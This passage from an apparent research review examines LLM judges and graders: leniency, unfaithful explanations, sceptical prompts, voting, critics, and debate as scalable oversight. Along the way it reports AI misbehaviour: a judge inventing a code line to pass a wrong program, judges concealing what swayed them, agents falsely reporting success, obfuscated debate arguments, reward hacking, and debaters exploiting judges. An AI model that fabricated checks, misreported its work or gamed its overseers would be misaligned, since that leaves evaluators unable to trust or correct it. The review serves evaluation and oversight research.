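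Braun's English counts suggest that models were less likely to accept a statement when the question asserted it, whichever word signalled acceptance. Part of the difference could come from the neutral version, which always listed the same option first and may have led models to choose that option more often.

On either reading, general agreeableness doesn't explain false acceptance. Nor does it fit the results in JUPE, where judges became stricter when the text beside an answer was empty or irrelevant. A judge can also accept a claim by answering "no", as one did when it deferred to an expert's assertion that a database migration had failed. But Braun's results are only indirect evidence about graders, because the models are old, all the texts were legal, and nobody was presenting or defending a piece of work.

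### Leniency without a claim

Graders can be lenient even when the text contains no claim about its own quality. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on whether AI responses broke any of 57 rules. The rules came from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge assessed 500 conversations, once with a single rule in the prompt (plus any rules needed to interpret it) and once with all 57. With the full set, the judge had to give a verdict on every rule before deciding whether the response had broken any of them.

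For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the share of responses that the judge marked as violations differed significantly between the two versions. In almost every such case, the judge was more lenient with the full set. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of a rule that forbids a model to pursue goals other than those it was given.

In a summary of their work, Liao and colleagues describe a user who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replies that it is generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks, and doesn't recommend asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice. When given the full set of rules, it wrote "I don't see major violations" and found none, even of that rule.

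The conversation was identical both times, so a persuasive explanation or false report cannot account for the change. The judge may give each rule less attention when there are many. It may also interpret one rule in light of the others. Liao and colleagues point out that courts read statutes this way and that doing so is sometimes appropriate.

The study has no independent record of which responses broke the rules, so the more lenient verdicts are not necessarily less accurate. A judge given only "be concise and conversational" may flag too many violations, and several of the largest differences concerned rules about style.

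Liao and colleagues also report that judges became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. They count a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of the increase would occur even if the judges did not become more lenient, because each extra check can raise a false alarm. If each separate check wrongly flagged 2% of responses, independently of the others, 57 checks would flag 68% of faultless responses at least once. The differences for individual rules are better evidence of leniency because false alarms don't accumulate across checks in those comparisons.

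An agent's grader often uses a long rubric. If the grader passes a false report, it may have treated the report as true, or it may have given too little weight to the one requirement the agent missed. Asking the grader about that requirement alone would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Do graders mention what influenced them?

The cause of a false acceptance would be easier to find if graders' explanations of their verdicts were reliable. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether they are by attaching labels to pairs of texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a brief reason. A sentence after the texts stated when each had been written or who had written it. The study then swapped the labels and repeated the comparisons.

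GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled "new" and the second "old", but in only 42 when the labels were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer in 58 and 42 pairs, respectively. Answers labeled as written by an expert or a human were also chosen more often than answers labeled as coming from an unknown source. Some of the other differences were only three to seven pairs, too few to mean much on their own.

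The judges never mentioned the labels in their reasons, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its instructions were to give a brief reason and, when judging answers to questions, to consider correctness and clarity. The pairs had no independently correct winner, so the study measures the labels' influence rather than false acceptance. But a label such as "written by an expert" is itself an unchallenged claim, and anyone who read only the judges' reasons would not know it had affected the verdict.

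A grader's account of its checks can also be false. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. A critic pointed out that this input would fail. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of checks in which the program had a special case that printed 1 for an input of 0, though the program contained no such line. The judge declared the solution correct with a confidence of 0.99.

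## Does telling the grader to be sceptical help?

If a grader accepts claims too readily, an evaluator can try rewriting its instructions or having several graders vote. Both are easy because neither requires fetching a database record or arguing against the answer. Sceptical instructions usually make a grader reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it becomes stricter without getting much better at distinguishing them.

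### Five one-sentence remedies

Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on 10 of the JUPE judges. Each remedy added one sentence to the judge's instructions. Every answer came with a persuasive explanation by a model that had seen the image, except in the first row of this table:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
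| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The instruction to be conservative raised the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 6.0 points (25% in relative terms), and having them solve the question first raised it by 3.1 points (13%). The explanations had lowered that rate by 15.8 points. The two warnings about the explanation changed almost nothing.

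Cai and colleagues also report that judges under the two better remedies accepted 11% to 12% more right answers than judges who saw no explanation. But their rejection rates for right answers were 3.0 and 2.0 points higher than those of judges who saw the explanation without a remedy. Based on the mean rates, the conservative instruction moved the decision criterion from about −0.95 to −0.79, while discriminability barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55.

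Most of the average gain came from two of the ten judges. With the conservative instruction, the share of wrong answers rejected rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B and 21.6 for Gemma 3-4B. The other eight gained 2.0 points on average, though one of them, InternVL3.5-8B, lost 1.0. Gemma 3-12B also rejected 24.8% of right answers with the instruction, up from 9.8% without it. Its discriminability was 0.64 both times, so its apparent improvement came entirely from a stricter criterion.

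Having the judge solve the question first has a better chance of helping it tell right answers from wrong ones, because it can then compare each answer with its own. Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly of the ten judges, increased its rejection of wrong answers from 30.8% to 37.4%, while its rejection of right ones stayed close to 5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the second most accurate, also improved: it rejected about as many wrong answers as before but 2.9 points fewer right ones. Gemma 3-4B, which answered only 38% of the questions correctly, increased its rejection of both right and wrong answers by about 10 points.

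Other studies also find that wording mainly changes a judge's strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four safety judges changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts when a lenient rubric replaced a strict one. At least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", so judges evidently do follow instructions about how strict to be. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. Longer, more detailed prompts reduced its measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little effect on accuracy. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of human-rights judgments, worked examples shifted the judges' thresholds but did not consistently improve agreement with humans.

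A harsher prompt can also affect some systems more than others, and so change their ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton told a judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" of explanations by four models. The scores fell and spread out, which Overton counts as an improvement, but there were no correct scores to compare them with, and a wider spread can be noise. For coherence, three of the models lost between 0.39 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, while gpt-oss lost 1.23 and dropped from third place to last. This is a single case, and an odd one, because the judge was also gpt-oss.

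### Changing what the judge reads

Advani tried remedies that went beyond a warning. He removed parts of the customer-service trajectories or made judges follow a procedure, and then measured how well they separated false successes from true ones. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
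| Full trajectory | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.529 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.560 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.529 |
| All the agent's words removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Step-by-step reading | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.519 |
| Task specification supplied | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – | 0.563 |

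Advani ran the last version on only three judges, which averaged 0.531 with the full trajectory.

Removing the agent's words is the most direct test of whether its claims cause the errors. If the claims were the main cause, judges should do much better without them. Three judges improved, by 0.029 to 0.072, but Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 got worse. Each score is based on about 200 trajectories, so differences of this size could be noise. The agent's words also contain useful information, such as its reasons for refusing a request, so the harm from removing them may have offset the benefit.

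This result shows that these judges were poor at separating the two groups even when they had no claim to believe. It doesn't rule out that the claims made judges more lenient, because AUROC would not change if a judge became equally more suspicious of every trajectory.

Judges using the checklist had to verify that the agent had made all the required tool calls and obtained any necessary confirmations, that the tools had reported success, that the actions matched the request, and that there were no errors, refusals or hand-offs. The checklist left the average unchanged, and reading turn by turn lowered it slightly. The prompts may partly explain these results. Advani's general instructions limited a judge to one line with its verdict and confidence, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers had no space to work through the list. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini do reason first, but DeepSeek-R1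 got worse with both procedures while o3-mini improved.

Advani also tried a sceptical wording, which warned that agents sometimes claim completion without carrying out the required actions. His table doesn't separate the results by wording, but he reports that no judge exceeded 0.65 with any of his three wordings.

### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues gave AI reviewers a more specific instruction. They had o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 review 50 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and 50 fabricated papers. In one version, each reviewer also had to label the paper "supported" or "fabrication risk" and quote passages as evidence.

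With this extra task, the share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. Almost all of the increase came from o3. GPT-4.1 went from raising concerns about 4.5% of the papers to raising none. The panel also accepted more papers, with the acceptance rate rising from 28% to 44%, or from 37% to 58% at the lower threshold.

The added warnings clearly did not make the panel stricter overall, but accepting more papers is not necessarily a worse result. Half of the papers were real, and Jiang and colleagues do not report the two halves separately, so the extra acceptances could all have been good papers.

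Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which the reviewers only looked for fabrication and did not write a review. These are the detection results for both versions:

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with detection | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review with detection | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
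| o4-mini, detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review with detection | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that detection is barely better than chance. That is fair for o4-mini and GPT-4.1, but o3 did better than its accuracy suggests, with a discriminability of about 1.0 in both versions. Its accuracy fell by ten points in the detection-only version because it flagged nearly everything, which is again a change of criterion.

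Even o3's result may not reflect an ability to detect fabrication. GPT-5 wrote all the fabricated papers, and the real ones came from conference authors, so o3 could have been responding to differences in style. A fairer test would use papers by the same writer, some reporting real experiments and others invented ones.

### Why a stated concern may not change the verdict

The reviewers returned the fabrication label and the overall score separately, and the procedure didn't make either depend on the other. A quality score also reflects a paper's clarity and importance, which a fabricated paper can have. A reviewer can therefore follow both instructions and still give a high score to a paper it flags for fabrication.

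Averaging scores can weaken a concern further. Suppose o3 flags possible fabrication in a paper and scores it 5, while the other two reviewers flag nothing and each score it 8. The average is 7, and the panel accepts the paper.

The reviewers also saw only the paper, so they could not follow up a suspicion. If they rejected every paper they doubted, they would reject many honest ones.

Jiang and colleagues propose requiring a senior reviewer's approval for flagged papers, which would certainly make the concern affect how a paper is handled. But at o3's rates from the review-with-detection version, the rule would hold up 45% of real papers and 82% of fabricated ones. If 1% of submissions were fabricated, the senior reviewer would see about 54 real papers for every fabricated one.

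### Voting

Several graders might catch what one misses. The classic argument for using more than one is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. Language-model graders tend to violate both conditions when they assess bad work.

To see what shared errors do, imagine nine judges who each accept 30 of 100 wrong answers and reject 10 of 100 right ones. Compare a majority vote with a rule that rejects an answer if any one judge objects:

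| | Majority vote | Any one judge can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, if all errors are independent | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, if 20 of them fool every judge | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected, if those errors are independent | 0 | 61 |

In the second row, each judge still accepts 30 wrong answers, but all the judges accept the same 20 of them. Voting removes most of the other errors but none of these 20, and adding more judges of the same kind would not help. The veto lets through few of the answers on which judges disagree, but it also rejects every correct answer that any one judge rejects.

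Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

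Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

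Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result from other data, where ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the overlap.

Majority voting can also make leniency worse. If three independent judges each accept 75% of wrong items, their majority vote accepts 84%. The Singapore group's judges were about this lenient towards invalid feedback on students' code, and Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items.

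A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, worked better. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid items and 4.5% of the valid ones. Letting any single judge veto an item would be much stricter, but it could still catch at most about 74% of the invalid items, because every judge missed the other 26%. It could also reject up to about 42% of the valid items, because only about 58% received the right label from all 14 judges.

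### Correcting the score but not the verdicts

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. Across the six models with human labels, the worst single judge's estimate was off by as much as 17.6 points. The majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the missing or badly formatted verdicts. The minority veto reduced it to 2.8.

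The veto's estimates were accurate largely because the invalid feedback it accepted offset the valid feedback it rejected. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, its estimate would be 93.5%, even though it accepts 69% of the invalid items. For a model whose feedback was valid only half of the time, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82%. Choosing four votes as the threshold also required human labels, so the veto doesn't remove the need for labelling.

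Their other method is a regression that estimates each model's true rate of valid feedback together with each judge's two error rates. It finds the 42 values that best explain the 196 pass rates that the 14 judges gave the 14 models, using the human-labelled feedback to anchor them. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good models both produce high pass rates. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as good as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

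The last figure makes the regression look slightly better than it is. When five of the six labelled models are used for calibration, only one is left for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, whereas 2.8 is the largest of six. The regression also assumes that error rates are equal across models, which Fiedler's results call into question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* relaxes a similar assumption by letting the rates differ between groups of outputs.

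A developer can use a correction of this kind to learn that 93% of a model's feedback is valid, rather than 97%. The correction doesn't show which items are invalid, so it doesn't help a student who receives one of them.

### When stricter grading is worth the cost

A stricter criterion can be the right choice even if discrimination stays the same, depending on how many items are wrong and how bad each kind of error is. In JUPE, the conservative instruction led the grader to reject 6 more of every 100 wrong answers and 3 more of every 100 right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, the instruction adds one false rejection for every two false acceptances it avoids. If only a tenth are wrong, it adds 4.5 false rejections for each false acceptance avoided, and is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

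Telling the grader to be sceptical is easiest to justify when a rejection leads to another check. A grader that doubts the airline agent's refund can trigger a database query, which does little harm if the refund is real. Scepticism is harder to justify when the grader's verdict is final, as when an honest paper is rejected with no further review.

An evaluator who wants a stricter grader should measure how often the judge they plan to use accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, both before and after changing the prompt. The same prompt sentence raised one JUPE judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's. If the grader returns a confidence or a graded rating, moving the cut-off is more predictable than rewording the prompt, because the evaluator can calculate the effect on labelled items without running the grader again.

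## Does adding a critic or an opponent help?

Telling a grader to be sceptical gives it no new information about the answer. A critic that assesses the answer before the grader decides might add some, and so might an opponent that argues for a different answer. Either can point out errors that the grader would miss. If either examines a claim and doesn't object, that is also a reason to believe the claim, and the reason is stronger the more often it objects to false claims.

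### When silence is evidence

Suppose a grader thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true. If there is no critic, the lack of an objection leaves that probability at 60%, because nobody would have objected to a false claim either.

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and a critic objects to 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It leaves 54 true claims and 4 false ones unchallenged, so about 93% of the unchallenged claims are true. If the critic objects to only 30% of the false claims, it leaves 28 of them unchallenged, and about 66% of the unchallenged claims are true.

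The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − share of true claims disputed) / (1 − share of false claims disputed)

A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. The better critic's silence multiplies those odds by 9, and the weaker critic's by about 1.3. If a critic disputes true and false claims equally often, its silence leaves the odds unchanged, however often it objects.

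The rule applies only to a critic that examined the claim and could have found it false. The airline's customer cannot see the database, so the customer's failure to dispute the refund is no evidence that the claim is true. A critic that reads only the agent's closing message is hardly better able to check it.

A critic's catch rate can also fall when whoever makes a claim is trying to get it past the critic. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who accepts a language model's claim only after it has passed enough checks. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance of ever accepting a false claim, but the proof requires a known upper limit on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever the model replies. An average catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes does not provide that required limit.

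Their example is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. The person picks one of its requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, the check finds the conflict 5% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the schedule has no conflicts from 60% to only 61%. Ten different checks would raise it to 75%. But people make mistakes, so each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

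Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. An evaluator therefore has to measure how well a particular critic's lack of objection predicts that an answer is correct.

### Why a judge might safely accept undisputed steps

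*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Suppose a debater supports its answer with two claims, supports each of those with two more, and continues for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million claims, too many for anyone to check. The opponent picks whichever of the first two claims it thinks is false, then one of the two claims beneath that, and so on until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge follows a single path of 20 steps and accepts everything else. This is reasonable because the opponent wins by exposing a false claim, so it would have attacked a different branch if that had been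 a better target. In the silence calculation, the theory assumes an opponent that catches nearly every false argument.

The assumption fails if the opponent can't find the false step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible steps without knowing which of them is wrong, and the opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the error in a reasonable time. If a false claim rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent can check ten, it finds the error 10% of the time. A judge who thought the claim was 60% likely to be true should then raise that estimate to only 62.5% when the opponent finds no error.

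Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. In their protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability but does not have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can therefore express doubt spread over many steps.

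Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game without much more computation than its opponent. The main assumption is stability, roughly that the answer must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. A long chain in which every step must hold can violate this assumption, because slight doubts about each step add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

### Debate against consultancy

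To measure what an opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. In the early experiments, the debaters and consultants could read a passage that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same when language models did the debating. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested language-model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see all the material. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly.

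Some of the early advantage therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Some probably also came from how the experiments set up consultancy. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it actually reached, which is closer to what a grader faces when a model explains its own work.

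### The May 2026 study

Elasky and colleagues, whose judges assessed stronger models' programs and ARC puzzle answers, used open consultancy as their baseline and let the judge see the whole task. They compared four formats:

| Format | What the judge read besides the task |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer |
| Consultancy | The answer and two speeches by the solver defending it |
| Critic only | The answer and the critic's first assessment |
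| Debate | The answer, the critic's assessment and two speeches from each side |

The critic was another copy of the solver's model. It read the answer and chose whether to agree or disagree, whereas most earlier debates forced the opponent to disagree. On programming problems, the critic was told that it would lose if it disputed an answer that the judge found correct. In each round, the two sides spoke at the same time and could see only what had come before. With one partial exception, the formats reused the same answers, so differences in verdicts came from the added text.

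The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The F1 score for wrong answers is:

F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

The F1 score for right answers is calculated the same way, but it counts right answers accepted instead of wrong answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 43%, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

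The five pairings gave these results. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, assuming the share of wrong answers was the same in both formats.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Wrong answers accepted in consultancy | Wrong answers accepted in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 61% | 33% |
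| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

Debate clearly helped the judges in the first three pairings. For the other two, the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. With that figure, the gains in the first three pairings ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

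The paper reports that debate lowered the false positive rate of these three judges by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, measured as a share of all answers, including the right ones. As a share of wrong answers only, false acceptances fell by 23 to 28 points, so debate prevented between a third and just over half of the false acceptances that occurred in consultancy. The judges rejected hardly any more right answers in debate than in consultancy.

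Adding a critic made Opus 4.5 better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a sceptical instruction had mostly shifted the JUPE judges' decision criterion. With only the solver's defence, Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of the 47 wrong answers and rejected 3 of the 72 right ones. In debate, it accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected 1 right one. Its discriminability rose from about 1.2 to 2.3, while its criterion barely changed. The 2.3 figure is rough because it depends on a single rejected answer.

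However, Opus 4.5 had accepted only 19 wrong answers when it saw the answer without any argument, and debate did not make it less likely to accept one. The critic's opening assessment alone raised its acceptance of wrong answers by 8.5 points and of right answers by 33.3 points, so the critic mainly stopped this judge from rejecting right answers.

### What separated the successes from the failures

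Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's statement instead of repeating it.

The published counts show how good each critic was. The fourth column of the next table applies the silence calculation to a claim with a 60% prior probability, counting the critic's agreement as silence. The fifth column is the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of the judge that saw only the answer.

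| Solver and critic / judge | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | 60% claim after the critic agrees | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 84% | +20 points | +18.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 87% | +16 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 74% | +12 | +14.0 |
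| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 73% | −6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 77% | +1 | +2.3 |

The Opus and gpt-oss critics were almost equally good, and their agreement was about equally informative. But Opus 4.5 gained 14 points from its critic, while gpt-oss-20B gained nothing because it could already classify the answers better than its critic could. The paper describes that critic's disadvantage as slight, though it is about six points based on the counts. An evaluator who measured only the critics would have expected similar results from the two pairings.

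None of the critics came close to catching 90% of wrong answers. Most of the errors they missed on the reviewed tasks involved frame inheritance, meaning they checked the answer only within the solver's assumptions. That may be partly because the critic and solver were the same model. The study did not vary this, so it cannot show whether a critic from a different model family would catch more.

The evidence for the judge's condition comes from Claude Opus, which read samples of the judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three successful judges had done their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases in every format. The share for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the share for Qwen3-4B fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. A critic can therefore make a judge do less checking of its own.

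With a critic, the judge properly checked the tree-building program that Qwen3.5-35B had passed after tracing a few easy cases. The critic argued that the smallest possible total was higher than the program assumed. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, made up an input neither side had tried, and rejected the program.

But the study can't separate the two conditions, because both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic's assessment could have helped the judge little, if at all, even if the judge had used it perfectly. In the successful ones, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic's verdict. Testing the second condition would require pairing a careless judge with a much better critic.

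Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. The ARC puzzles and the programming problems involved different models, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results come from the tasks or the models. Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis and suggest that evaluators measure the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

### What the extra speeches added

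The two rounds of speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the successful judges' verdicts, which matched those in the critic-only format for 94% to 99% of answers. For Qwen3-4B, the speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, making it more lenient without improving its macro-F1.

An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit from one independent assessment, at a lower cost. By the study's estimates, the critic-only format cost $0.76 per puzzle with the Opus models and the full debate cost $1.55, excluding the cost of writing the original answer.

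Adding more text in favour of the answer did not substitute for a critic. When two independent consultants each wrote and defended an answer to the programming problems, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-35B, which could easily be noise, and fell by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

Rebuttals may still be useful when developers train models with debate, which the May study did not test. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) than training on ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found the same year that training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

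### A better judge has less to gain

The gain for the first Qwen pairing depended on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, it was 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The advantage shrank because judging improved in consultancy, while macro-F1 in debate stayed between 83% and 85%.

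The simpler prompt left out instructions to distrust the solver's defence, to trace an example and find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. With it, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 in consultancy rose by about 8 points, so part of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that worsened the judge's performance when it had no critic. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted.

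An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate raised the judge's false positive rate from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the benchmark. One task called for a series that included both its first and last dates, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. The team's automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Rerunning the debates on the corrected tasks would show whether these problems fully explain the result.

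### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and language-model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, a single copy defended either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions.

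A judge who picks the right statement after a debate may have known the answer already. To control for this, Carro and colleagues first asked each human judge a general question, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. They then asked which of two specific statements was true and how confident the judge was. After the debate or consultancy, they asked the specific question again, so each judge's first answer served as a baseline. They also tried to include similar numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs.

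The accuracy of the 92 people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The underlying changes show the difference more clearly:

| | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. Consultancy changed more answers overall, but was about as likely to mislead people as to correct them. It also raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

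These counts match the published percentages, and the improvement in debate remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the result is weaker than the title suggests. A final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The groups also differed at the start, when 48 people in consultancy had the right general belief and 32 the wrong one, while the debate group was almost evenly split. Based on the counts, the change in accuracy was about 19 points better in debate than in consultancy (95% interval roughly 2 to 36). The difference in final accuracy alone is not significant.

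After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. The participants' accuracy was 58.4%, also not significantly above chance.

For models, the study used two setups. In one, the models answered from what they already knew. In the other, the prompt assigned them a right or wrong general belief. These are the results for the five commercial models:

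| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
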